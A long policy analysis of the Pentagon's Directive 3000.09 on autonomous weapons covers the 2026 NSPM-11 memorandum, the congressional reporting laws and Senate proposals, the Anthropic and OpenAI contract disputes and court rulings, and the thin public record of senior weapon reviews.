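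Respecting the chain of command could also mean staying within orders. The software would then keep the drone within the commander's limits on area, time and targets, and the drone could not widen those limits based on anything it learned in flight. The 2023 text already requires most of this.

A more demanding interpretation would cover where the order came from. For example, a crew could launch the drone at a radar site without its commander's approval. Even if the manufacturer didn't interfere and the drone stayed inside its search box, the chain of command would have played no part in the attack. To prevent this, the drone or its control software would have to check for a valid order before launch. The memorandum's wording allows such a rule but doesn't require one.

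Because of the reference to a "lawful objective," an officer who orders a massacre is arguably acting outside the chain of command as the memorandum defines it, and a weapon that respected the chain would have to refuse. The White House probably did not mean this, since the rest of the document is meant to stop AI companies from limiting what the military does with their products. The phrase more likely restates a duty that people already have.

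The effect may also be narrower than the directive's, because Section 3(a) refers to AI systems, while the directive covers autonomous weapons whether or not they use AI.

### Reactions to the order

Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Secretary Hegseth on June 12 and asked him to answer six questions by June 26. He warned that a rushed update to the directive could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgment.

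In the letter, Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied the possibility that adversaries would use accidents with autonomous weapons to get allies to close their bases or airspace to American forces. He also asked whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory, and what protected civilians there. The remaining questions covered friendly fire, the balance between speed and resistance to enemy manipulation, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office, had staff dedicated to preventing and responding to civilian harm.

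An enemy who can't defeat an American drone might still trick it into hitting a village beside an American airfield, and the host government might then close the airfield. The 2023 text requires testing against decoys and other countermeasures, but reviewers only have to consider how well the weapon works and whom it might hurt, not the diplomatic damage a single accident could do. The text also doesn't require anyone to tell an ally that the weapon is in its country.

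Gallego also asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations. The 2023 text may not apply to software that only makes recommendations, so a full answer would have had to address the dispute over which software the directive covers.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind the Maven targeting software, was calmer about the order but worried about the 90-day deadline. In Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, he said the memorandum was not "a dramatic break" and that it emphasized the right things about testing. But he warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen." He thought modest changes to the directive were feasible in 90 days, but a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly.

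The memorandum's schedule makes that concern more serious. It gives officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, so the Pentagon had to update its weapons policy a month before those methods were due. The gap would have mattered little if the update kept the existing testing rules, but if it replaced them, officials would have had to guess what the standard methods would be.

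Horowitz found "a lot more continuity here than change", and told Breaking Defense that the update had been announced before the memorandum. Horowitz and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, gave separate assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz welcomed the emphasis on a human chain of command and suggested that the update could make the directive easier for the public to understand, but questioned whether anyone trusted the Trump White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI. Horowitz argued that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect checks and balances. Nguyen wanted Congress to write the revised weapons rules into law once the Pentagon had issued them.

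Horowitz helped write the Biden administration's policies, so he has some reason to see continuity with them. Even so, his assessment is mostly right about the memorandum, which doesn't abolish the senior review or exempt a particular weapon. But it can't establish what the Pentagon would do with the directive, which both Horowitz and Shanahan said depended on the details of the update.

### Whether the update appeared

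A search of news reports and the web on December 6, 2026, three months after the deadline, found no public version of the update and no report that the Pentagon had issued one. The search did not cover the Pentagon's live directives website, so the Pentagon could have posted a new text there without announcing it. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending.

The Pentagon may also have finished the update without releasing it. It cleared both the 2012 and 2023 versions for public release, but NSPM-11 doesn't require it to release the new one. By law the Pentagon must notify Congress's defense committees when it changes the directive, but it doesn't have to make that notice public.

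NSPM-11 also said that a classified annex addressing "sensitive national security issues" would follow within the same 90 days. This appears to be an annex to the memorandum rather than to the directive. The public text doesn't indicate whether it deals with autonomous weapons, so it could contain rules on them that outsiders would never see.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon kept changing related policies. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) described a memo intended to reform slow approvals for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on guidance for setting up a new command that Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. Both documents suggest that the department was preparing to use more autonomous weapons without waiting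 for a new directive, though neither is the update itself.

As far as the public record shows, the 2023 text is still in force, because NSPM-11 ordered a replacement without suspending it. The new 12-page limit on directives may affect the replacement as much as anything in the memorandum. If the drafters meet that limit by moving material into a lower-level instruction, the obvious choice is the list of findings that the senior officials must make. An under secretary could then change that list without the Deputy Secretary's signature.

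## The directive's legal force: waivers, statutes and contracts

Directive 3000.09 binds the people who develop, buy and field weapons for the Pentagon, but it constrains the leaders they answer to much less. Its authority comes from the Secretary of Defense, who has "authority, direction, and control" over the department under section 113 of Title 10. The Deputy Secretary signs directives using powers delegated by the Secretary. The directive "assigns responsibilities" to particular officials, so a military service can't treat it as advice.

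Service members who ignore the directive could be committing a crime. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the military's criminal law, punishes those who disobey a lawful general regulation or neglect their duties. If an Air Force general knew that the radar-hunting drone needed senior review and gave it to combat units anyway, a prosecutor would probably charge neglect of duty rather than disobeying a regulation. Much of the directive instructs organizations rather than individuals, and under the Manual for Courts-Martial, general guidelines may not be enforceable as orders. But a court-martial is hard to imagine, and the general's superiors would more likely halt the program.

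The directive does not restrain the department's leaders, who can rewrite it. If the President or the Secretary ordered the Air Force to field the drone without a review, the order would in practice override the directive, which rests on their own authority, but it could not override a statute or the law of war.

In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz told Schneider that the worries about AI weapons change if you believe "the Pentagon will follow its own rules". When Schneider asked about leaders who don't follow them, Horowitz answered that this would be a reason not to do business with the Pentagon at all, rather than an argument about autonomous weapons. That is a fair point about the weapons, but a rule that Congress or a court can also enforce protects better against such leaders than one that only the department enforces.

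### Why a lawsuit would probably fail

A humanitarian group that learned a drone had not received the senior review the directive requires would have trouble getting a court to hear the case, because federal courts require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury of their own, as the Supreme Court held in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). A family whose house the drone destroyed would have such an injury but would face other obstacles. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to hear claims by the owners of a Sudanese factory destroyed by American missiles, holding that the claims raised political questions that judges should not decide.

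Courts sometimes make agencies follow their own rules. In *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), the Supreme Court sided with a man facing deportation because a regulation entitled him to an immigration board's independent judgment, which he said he had not received. But in *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970), the Court let an agency relax a procedural rule that existed mainly to help the agency do its own work. Senior review resembles the rule in *American Farm Lines* because it helps Pentagon leaders make decisions and gives no particular person a right to a hearing.

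The Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency, also excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war." That exclusion might not cover a fielding decision made in a Washington office, but the other obstacles would remain, and judges would probably be reluctant to second-guess the department during a war.

NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, expressly creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so nobody could use it to sue over the missed deadline for updating the directive.

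### The waiver

The directive allows the Deputy Secretary to waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need," a condition that doesn't depend on how much anyone knows about the weapon's safety. Under the 2023 text, any one of the senior reviewers may request a waiver. The Secretary of the Air Force isn't one of them, so the Air Force would first have to persuade an under secretary or the Vice Chairman to make the request.

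A waiver covers "most aspects" of the review, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The rest of the directive would still apply, so the Air Force would have to design the drone to allow appropriate judgment, test it under realistic conditions, give it controls that operators can understand, and train the people who use it. Separate Pentagon policy would also require a legal review.

A waiver also leaves the law of war in force, because it comes from treaties and federal law that a Deputy Secretary has no power to suspend. Horowitz told Schneider that what keeps humans involved in battlefield decisions "has nothing to do with" the directive and comes instead from those treaties and from separate policy on the use of force. He is mostly right, though the directive also tells commanders to use these weapons with appropriate care. A commander who sends the drone over a city must still distinguish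 military targets from civilians and weigh the likely harm, even if the Deputy Secretary waived the review.

In practice, a waiver would remove the people who check whether the service has done its duty. If a war began when the Air Force had finished half of its planned tests, the service would still need "sufficient confidence" in the drone, but a waiver would let it decide for itself that half the tests were enough, while under great pressure to approve the drone.

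There is still a good case for a waiver. The directive sets no deadline for senior review, and a delay can kill people too, for instance if enemy radars are guiding missiles onto American aircraft every night. A short waiver for one region would meet that need with less risk than an open-ended one. Another part of NSPM-11 limits certain exceptions for AI vendors to one year. A similar limit would suit weapons, because an urgent need can pass while the weapon stays in service.

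### What Congress has enacted

Congress has not written the directive into law, but it has required the Pentagon to report on it. The Congressional Research Service lists three provisions in successive National Defense Authorization Acts (NDAAs), the annual laws that set defense policy:

- Section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, describe the change and explain the reasons for it.
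- Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires a "comprehensive report" every year, through December 31, 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires notice to Congress of any waiver issued under the directive.

The waiver notice must describe the weapon, the rationale and the waiver's expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The duration requirement suggests that Congress expects waivers to be temporary, though an estimate doesn't limit how long they can last.

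Congress receives information under these laws but cannot veto the Pentagon's decisions. The Pentagon could abolish senior review and comply with section 251 by sending an explanation four weeks later. If Congress objected, it would have to pass a law or withhold money. Either would be slow, but committees that control a department's budget can often get what they want by threatening it.

The laws also leave gaps. If a program office decides that its drone is semi-autonomous, the drone needs no senior review, so there is no waiver to report. The decision stays in the program's files, even though a wrong decision may matter more than a waiver. A direct order from the Secretary to field an unreviewed weapon also may not count as a waiver "under" the directive. The annual report might reveal such cases, but section 1066 covers "lethal autonomous weapon systems", a term the directive doesn't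 use, so the Pentagon has some room to decide what to include.

All these reports go to Congress, and the public may never see them. In 2023 Human Rights Watch called for more transparency about reviews, to build trust and help outsiders monitor the policy. Notifying the committees only partly meets that request.

Congress may also find it harder to check what it receives. On November 20, 2026, President Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House and the contracting agency "immediately" when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch. Contractors must also withhold communications that officials decide are privileged, according to a summary published with the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). If a committee doubted the Pentagon's reasons for a waiver and asked the drone's manufacturer,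 the manufacturer would have to tell the White House, which could try to limit the answer.

### The Senate's proposal for 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 act would regulate the weapons themselves, with rules on supervision, termination, target-selection records and incident reports. It would also write the existing review into law, so the Deputy Secretary could no longer remove it by signing a new directive.

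The Arms Control Association reports that the draft expands the directive's standard on human judgment by also requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force." Responsibility is easier to preserve than judgment, because a commander can be responsible for a drone's mistake after giving the attack almost no thought. The added phrase therefore establishes who is accountable for a mistake but does little to prevent it.

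Another clause would require the systems to comply with international law, the rules of engagement and "Department of Defense policy." Violating the directive could then also violate a statute. But the Pentagon would still write the policy, so it could make a practice legal by changing the directive, except where the statute set its own requirement.

*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Arizona senator Mark Kelly's provision in the draft defense bill would "effectively override" NSPM-11 by preventing the Pentagon from eliminating human involvement in lethal decisions. A statute would prevail over a presidential memorandum where they conflict, but these two may not conflict, because NSPM-11 doesn't order the Pentagon to remove people from those decisions. According to the Arms Control Association, the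 committee largely endorses the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The proposed incident repository would be more useful if it also covered targeting software. On the first day of the war with Iran, a missile hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who argued that the Maven targeting software had relied on old information. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016. If Baker is right, the missile could have worked perfectly, and the error would not appear in a repository of weapon malfunctions. If the repository also included mistaken targeting recommendations, officials might look for other out-of-date entries.

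The draft's clearest prohibition would forbid using AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The Pentagon's existing promise to keep a human in the loop for such decisions is only a policy, which a later administration could withdraw. The ban wouldn't stop AI from warning of an incoming attack or helping to choose nuclear targets, so a president could make the final decision while relying on AI for nearly everything that led up to it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on AI for nuclear targeting in a separate bill, but the committee left it out.

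Senator Adam Schiff's rival HALO Act focuses on who would be in charge. The text published by GovInfo defines a "designated commander" as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over a weapon. This would give investigators a particular officer to question, but that officer may be far from the attack and would probably know less about it than the person who launched the weapon.

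The committee's text has some support in both parties. It mostly follows a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into its draft. The committee voted 18 to 9 to send the whole defense bill to the Senate. Kelly voted against it despite the provision on autonomous weapons, citing the bill's $1.15 trillion cost and the war with Iran. The committee reported the bill on June 15 (Bill Sponsor, *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026).

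The House passed its own version in July by 216 to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Commentary from the Institute for Law & AI mentions autonomous weapons provisions in the 2027 drafts, but the detailed public accounts describe the Senate's text. It is unclear whether the House bill has matching rules. If it doesn't, negotiators could drop the Senate's rules from the final version.

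In mid-November *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of a separate spending bill, still cited the NDAA by its Senate bill number. By early December there was no public sign that Congress had passed a final version. The Senate's rules were therefore still a proposal, while the three reporting laws were in force.

### Contracts and the dispute with Anthropic

A directive doesn't bind a private company, but a contract can use it to define what each side must do. For example, the Pentagon could require a drone maker to meet the directive's testing rules. A supplier can also try to use a contract to hold the Pentagon to the policy or to stricter limits.

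Anthropic wanted stricter limits. Its terms prohibited using its AI model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and demanded that the company accept that language by February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26.

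The prohibition on autonomous warfare was much stricter than the directive, which lets the Pentagon field autonomous weapons after approval. The term "any lawful use", by contrast, could allow uses that the directive forbids, because fielding a weapon without senior review breaks Pentagon policy but isn't necessarily illegal. A company that had agreed to the term might therefore have no basis for objecting.

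Amodei said autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current frontier AI wasn't reliable enough to power fully autonomous ones, as Transformer reported in the days after the refusal. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making such systems more reliable. The government cited national security in rejecting any restrictions, according to Metz in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. A military has reason to resist such terms, because if a commander and a supplier disagree about what counts as autonomous warfare, the commander doesn't want to have to resolve it with the supplier's lawyers during a battle.

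Horowitz thought the fight was needless. In the interview with Schneider, he agreed with Anthropic that large language models weren't ready for autonomous weapons, but said the Pentagon wasn't asking for such weapons and that one would struggle to pass the department's own review. People who doubt that the Pentagon would follow its own policy would still have reason to want a contractual prohibition, because it adds a check from outside the department. Horowitz also complained that Anthropic's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning, which would make a prohibition based on it hard to apply.

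Hours after Hegseth moved against Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. One of its published limits was "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The agreement refers to Directive 3000.09, and OpenAI said a human would remain in the loop "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." Transformer called the company's limits "pretty thin." That condition on human control may exclude very little, since the directive doesn't require a human to approve each attack.

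The contract's reference to policy could still matter if it makes compliance with the directive a binding term. OpenAI could then claim that the Pentagon broke the contract by using its model in a weapon that had not gone through a required review. This would give OpenAI a legal interest in the directive that humanitarian groups lack. A valid waiver would probably defeat the claim, because the Pentagon would have followed the policy. Loosening the directive might also defeat it, unless the contract fixes the 2023 version as the standard.

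OpenAI also relied on technical limits. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, not on weapons, and use programs called classifiers to check how people were using them. Horowitz was fairly sympathetic to the cloud limit, because an effective autonomous weapon generally can't depend on a data link. But a weapon with a good link can also select its own targets, and Anthropic rejected the distinction between running models in the cloud and running them on weapons.

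A source who knew about the negotiations told The Verge that the classifiers couldn't confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack, and that OpenAI couldn't use them to block something the government considered legal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the company does not "get to make operational decisions" about the Pentagon's use of its technology.

### The court cases

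On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a "significant supply chain risk." Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. The Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic sued in both Washington and California because the government had used two different laws against it.

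The company argued that the Pentagon was punishing it for its views, had skipped required procedures and had exceeded its authority. It also pointed out that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the decision, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtained vital AI during a war.

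In California, Judge Rita Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in March, as Parloff noted in Lawfare. In the summer, the court found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticizing the department's views on AI, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

On September 25, the Washington court reached the opposite result under the other law by a two-to-one vote. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing functions the department considered authorized and necessary. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work.

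Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued in its petition that the majority's rule would give the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the argument as a warning that the Pentagon could punish American companies for refusing its demands. The court had not decided on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

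Anthropic had lost contracts and could invoke a statute or the Constitution. It got hearings in two courts and won in one, although neither court was deciding whether the Pentagon had followed Directive 3000.09. An outsider complaining only that the Pentagon had skipped a senior review might never get a ruling on the merits.

### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

NSPM-11's rule against companies disabling military AI systems also covers their ability to prevent the systems' use. Agencies must enforce it through contract clauses "or other means", so it applies to what suppliers are able to do as well as what their contracts allow.

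Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers work the companies do as subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year for needs such as operations or testing, but must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

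Crowell & Moring describes this as an order to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The White House text is narrower on its face, because asking for a contractual restriction is different from having a switch that can turn a system off, and a single refusal is not a repeated pattern. Still, an agency could treat a company's insistence on restrictions as one of the "unnecessary barriers" to deployment that the memorandum is meant to eliminate, so the law firm's reading may prove right in practice.

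The rule against disabling systems makes sense for weapons. If a drone maker could shut down its drones remotely, an enemy who broke into the company's network might do the same, and a company executive could stop an attack the President had ordered. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the safeguards OpenAI announced in February. A company that hosts a model in its own cloud can usually cut off access, and a classifier that blocks a forbidden request prevents use of the system. The Pentagon could solve this by hosting the model itself and approving each classifier in advance, but it would then control the safeguards that were supposed to limit it.

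## How the review has been used since 2012

The Pentagon appears never to have publicly named a weapon that passed senior review, failed it or received a waiver. In 2019 it said no weapon had needed the review. Since 2023 its officials have declined to answer the question, though one said the process had started.

### From "none" to no comment

The 2019 statement followed a badly worded Army notice asking companies for ideas for ATLAS, the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System. The system would help crews of ground combat vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than they could by hand. The notice led to headlines about killing machines. Breaking Defense's *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) blamed the name and the jargon, since soldiers use "engage" for anything from destroying a target to talking with a tribal elder. The Army left the program unchanged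 but reworded the notice to cite Directive 3000.09 and insisted that a person would always make the final decision to fire.

The article also raised the possibility that the directive's waiver had already been used to hide lethal AI in secret programs. More than six years after the directive was issued, Elissa Smith, a Pentagon spokesperson, told the reporter that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review".

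The reporter took this as a denial, but it doesn't quite answer the question, because a weapon with a waiver doesn't have to undergo the review either. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* later acknowledged that either no program had the features that trigger the review, or any that did had received a waiver. The first seems more likely. Under the 2012 text, all three reviewers had to ask the Deputy Secretary for a waiver, and they probably wouldn't have done that for a weapon nobody was known to be building.

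Officials became less forthcoming after the 2023 rewrite. On January 30, 2023, five days after the new text came out, campaigners asked a Pentagon official whether any weapon had gone through review under the old version. According to Human Rights Watch's notes, the official replied that the department was "constantly having conversations about weapon systems" and how they fell under the directive, but that he could not comment on individual weapons. The question could be answered without naming a weapon, and Smith had answered a similar one by giving a total.

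DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) describes months of similar replies, with one exception. In August 2023, a senior official who worked on autonomy and AI said, "We have started that process." The official was unsure how much more to say because "it's not unclassified", but said the department was putting the rigor of the directive's new version into practice.

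This is the best public evidence that anyone has used the review. It doesn't prove that a particular weapon had entered the review, since "that process" could mean setting up the working group. But the Pentagon had already announced the working group in a public document, so it would have had little reason to classify the group's creation.

The refusals are weaker evidence. If the Pentagon said "none" whenever that was true, its first "no comment" would reveal that a review had begun, so officials who expect to need secrecy later have to start refusing early. That could justify silence about particular weapons, but it is a poor reason to withhold a yearly total, from which an enemy would learn very little.

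The Congressional Research Service has also become more cautious about saying whether the United States has lethal autonomous weapons. The May 2023 edition of its primer said that the country "does not currently have" them. By January 2025, the primer said only that the country was "not known to" have them. The March 2026 edition says that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing or has developed them. The primer relies on officials' public statements, so these changes may reflect more careful editing rather than new weapons.

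### Replicator

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, who had approved the new directive that January, announced Replicator. The plan was to field thousands of cheap, expendable drones within about two years to keep pace with China. In *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, Bajak (2023) of the Associated Press expected the program to force the Pentagon to decide which AI was trustworthy enough to put in weapons. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon.

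Hicks said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. She was right that the two differ, since some of the drones could be unarmed or semi-autonomous. She also pointed out that the military had been using autonomous weapons such as Aegis and Phalanx for decades. But both are defensive systems of the kind that the directive exempts from senior review, so their record is weak evidence of how the Pentagon would handle a cheap drone that hunts for targets.

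Hicks also had two roles that could conflict. As Deputy Secretary, she was the only official who could waive senior review, and she was also leading Replicator, which had a two-year deadline. There is no public sign that she waived review for Replicator. Still, the power to waive a safety review is better held by someone who isn't responsible for meeting the deadline.

### The reports Congress required

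The annual report that Congress ordered in the fiscal 2025 defense act should answer many of these questions. According to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024), the bill required the report to list every lethal autonomous weapon that senior officials have approved or granted a waiver under the directive, with the dates, as well as the weapons still under review and those that officials did not approve. The first report was due on December 31, 2025. According to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, an entry in a database of AI laws, it should cover any period the Secretary considers relevant, so it could go back to 2012.

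A brief web and news search in December 2026 found no public copy of the report. That is only weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline, because the law requires it to send the report to the defense committees, which don't have to publish it. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, so the Pentagon could put every weapon's name there and leave the rest nearly empty.

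Searches also found no disclosed waiver. According to AGORA, the fiscal 2026 act gives the Pentagon 30 days to tell Congress about any waiver, again in unclassified form with an optional classified annex. Waivers issued before the act could still appear in the annual report.

### Why the record is so thin

One explanation, fairly convincing for the years up to 2019, is that no weapon needed the review. The weapons with well-known automatic modes were defensive. Besides Aegis and Phalanx, they included C-RAM (the Army's land-based version of Phalanx) and active protection systems, which shoot down missiles aimed at a tank. Programs meant for attack, such as ATLAS, left the decision to fire with a person. Other programs were still experiments, which don't need approval. As late as 2023, Breaking Defense counted the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord uncrewed ships among these experiments.

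The military may also have had little interest in weapons that would need the review. Breaking Defense reported in 2019 that every officer and official its reporter had spoken to on the subject, over at least eight years, wanted AI to help people rather than replace them. These interviews are consistent with the Pentagon's claim that no weapon had needed the review, though they don't show what was in classified budgets.

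This explanation has become less convincing since then. The war in Ukraine has shown how easily jamming can cut a drone off from its operator, and Horowitz gives this as one reason for updating the directive. A military that expects its radio links to fail has a strong reason to want drones that can finish an attack without them. Any drone that had to search for targets after losing contact would need review.

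Another explanation is that the directive discouraged people from pursuing autonomous weapons. Horowitz writes that before the rewrite many people inside the Pentagon believed it prohibited them, and that such myths created "imaginary — and then real — barriers" to developing them. For example, the CSIS commentary corrects General Murray, who led the command responsible for modernizing the Army, for describing a rule that a human must take part in the decision. An officer who believes this rule exists will not ask a company for a weapon that works any other way.

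These accounts show that people misunderstood the policy, but they don't identify a weapon that the military gave up as a result. Such cases would be hard to find, since there is no file on a proposal that nobody wrote. Horowitz favors wider use of autonomous weapons, so he has a reason to emphasize the barriers, though he was well placed to see them. If confusion had been the main obstacle, requests for review should have increased once the 2023 text explained the process. The remark from August 2023 fits this, but in May 2025 Horowitz was still complaining that the same myths were holding the department back.

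Deterrence isn't always bad. If a service drops a drone because it knows the drone can't distinguish a tank from a school bus, the review requirement has served its purpose without a review taking place. Deterrence does harm when a service drops a weapon that would have passed or that didn't need review at all.

The last explanation is secrecy, which fits the period since 2023 best. One official implied that the work was classified, and others have refused to give even totals. Secrecy fits the earlier period badly, because a secret review before March 2019 would make Smith's statement false. It therefore seems most likely that exemptions, low demand and some confusion kept the number of reviews at zero until at least 2019, and that secrecy now hides what has happened since.

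Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, once said the Pentagon wanted adversaries "to wonder what's behind the black curtain." The Pentagon's silence serves that purpose whether or not it has any weapons to hide.

The annual reports to Congress could directly test the secrecy explanation, because they must list approvals, refusals and pending reviews. They are less useful for distinguishing between the other two explanations. A report with no entries could mean that every program was exempt or that nobody dared to propose a weapon that needed review, and the law doesn't require the reports to list weapons that program offices declared exempt.

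The 2023 text calls for written exemption determinations. If these showed that dozens of programs considered autonomy and stayed within an exemption, the first explanation would look right. But the 2012 text didn't require them, so there may be no records for the first decade. To detect deterrence, someone would have to interview program managers and check whether early requirements for autonomy disappeared from later drafts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, could do this.

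### Two real programs

The Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted ones. In 2023 the program was still experimental, and it was too early for senior review. Horowitz wrote in 2025 that the aircraft were designed to fly and do many other things autonomously, but that a human pilot flying with them would still oversee the use of force.

"Oversee" could mean that the pilot selects each target, which would make the aircraft semi-autonomous and exempt. It could also mean that the aircraft selects targets and the pilot can only call off an attack. The aircraft would then be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and the Air Force would need approval to use it for offensive missions. The first reading is more natural, because Horowitz contrasts the present aircraft with a future version that finds and attacks bombers by itself. But he is describing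 it as a former official, and the Air Force doesn't appear to have published its own determination.

At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on May 19, 2026, Senator Joni Ernst referred to the first combat use of LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone, in operations against Iran. Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, said the Pentagon had been able "to try in theater" and then speed up work to make LUCAS a program of record, meaning an established program with its own funding, according to the hearing transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026).

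Under the directive, using a drone in combat counts as fielding it, even if the Pentagon is still trying it out. If LUCAS could select its own targets over Iran, it needed approval or a waiver before it flew. If it only flew to coordinates that an operator had chosen, it was probably semi-autonomous and needed neither. Ernst and Michael didn't say in their opening statements which was the case. If the Deputy Secretary waived the review after the notification law took effect in December 2025, Congress should have been notified within 30 days.

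Later in the hearing, Ernst told Michael that the military was pairing AI-driven targeting with autonomous weapons faster than the directive's drafters had foreseen, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. She was complaining that the rule was outdated, which isn't evidence that anyone had broken it. Senators also use "autonomous" more loosely than the directive defines it. But the combination she described could include the directive's hardest case, in which an operator only relays targets that software has picked.

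### Who would do the reviewing in 2026

The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 budget request would sharply increase funding for autonomous weapons, which The Cipher Brief called a "$55 billion bet" in a headline. It would also cut the budget of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

The services run most operational tests themselves, so they could still test drones after the cut, but fewer people outside the services would be left to judge whether the tests were any good. The director's office also helps prepare senior reviews and can order new tests after a software update. The Senate's draft defense bill would add to its duties. Congress could reject the cut, but if it agrees to it, it should at least not assign the office more work.

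Michael told the hearing that he now oversees the Chief Digital and AI Office and the center that manages test resources. The AI office has its own seat on the working group, and Michael is one of the three officials who must approve a weapon before formal development. He described his mandate as delivering technology "at velocity and scale." Putting these offices under one official may well reduce duplication, as he said, but it also makes it harder for the AI office to object to a weapon he wants. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman can still refuse approval.

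The pace of buying adds to the pressure. An Army official at the same hearing described a new program that aims to give soldiers prototypes within months, under the principle that "speed is more important than perfection". That principle is sensible for a cargo drone, but if a drone selects its own targets, the senior officials would also have to finish the fielding review within those months, and the directive gives them no extra staff for it.

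The Pentagon has also been creating new organizations to buy and use these weapons. The address on Senator Gallego's June letter to Hegseth (Gallego, 2026) suggests that one of them, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, works through Special Operations Command. If the group belongs to that command, the command's head would be responsible for submitting its weapons for review. Gallego also asked about the group's civilian-harm staff, and there appears to be no public reply. The size of the Pentagon's budget for autonomous weapons doesn't show how the group is staffed, because the department could spend nearly all of the money on hardware.

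In July 2026, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. A single manager could help the directive work, for instance by making every program apply the same test for a "specific target group". But if that test were too lenient, every program would make the same mistake.

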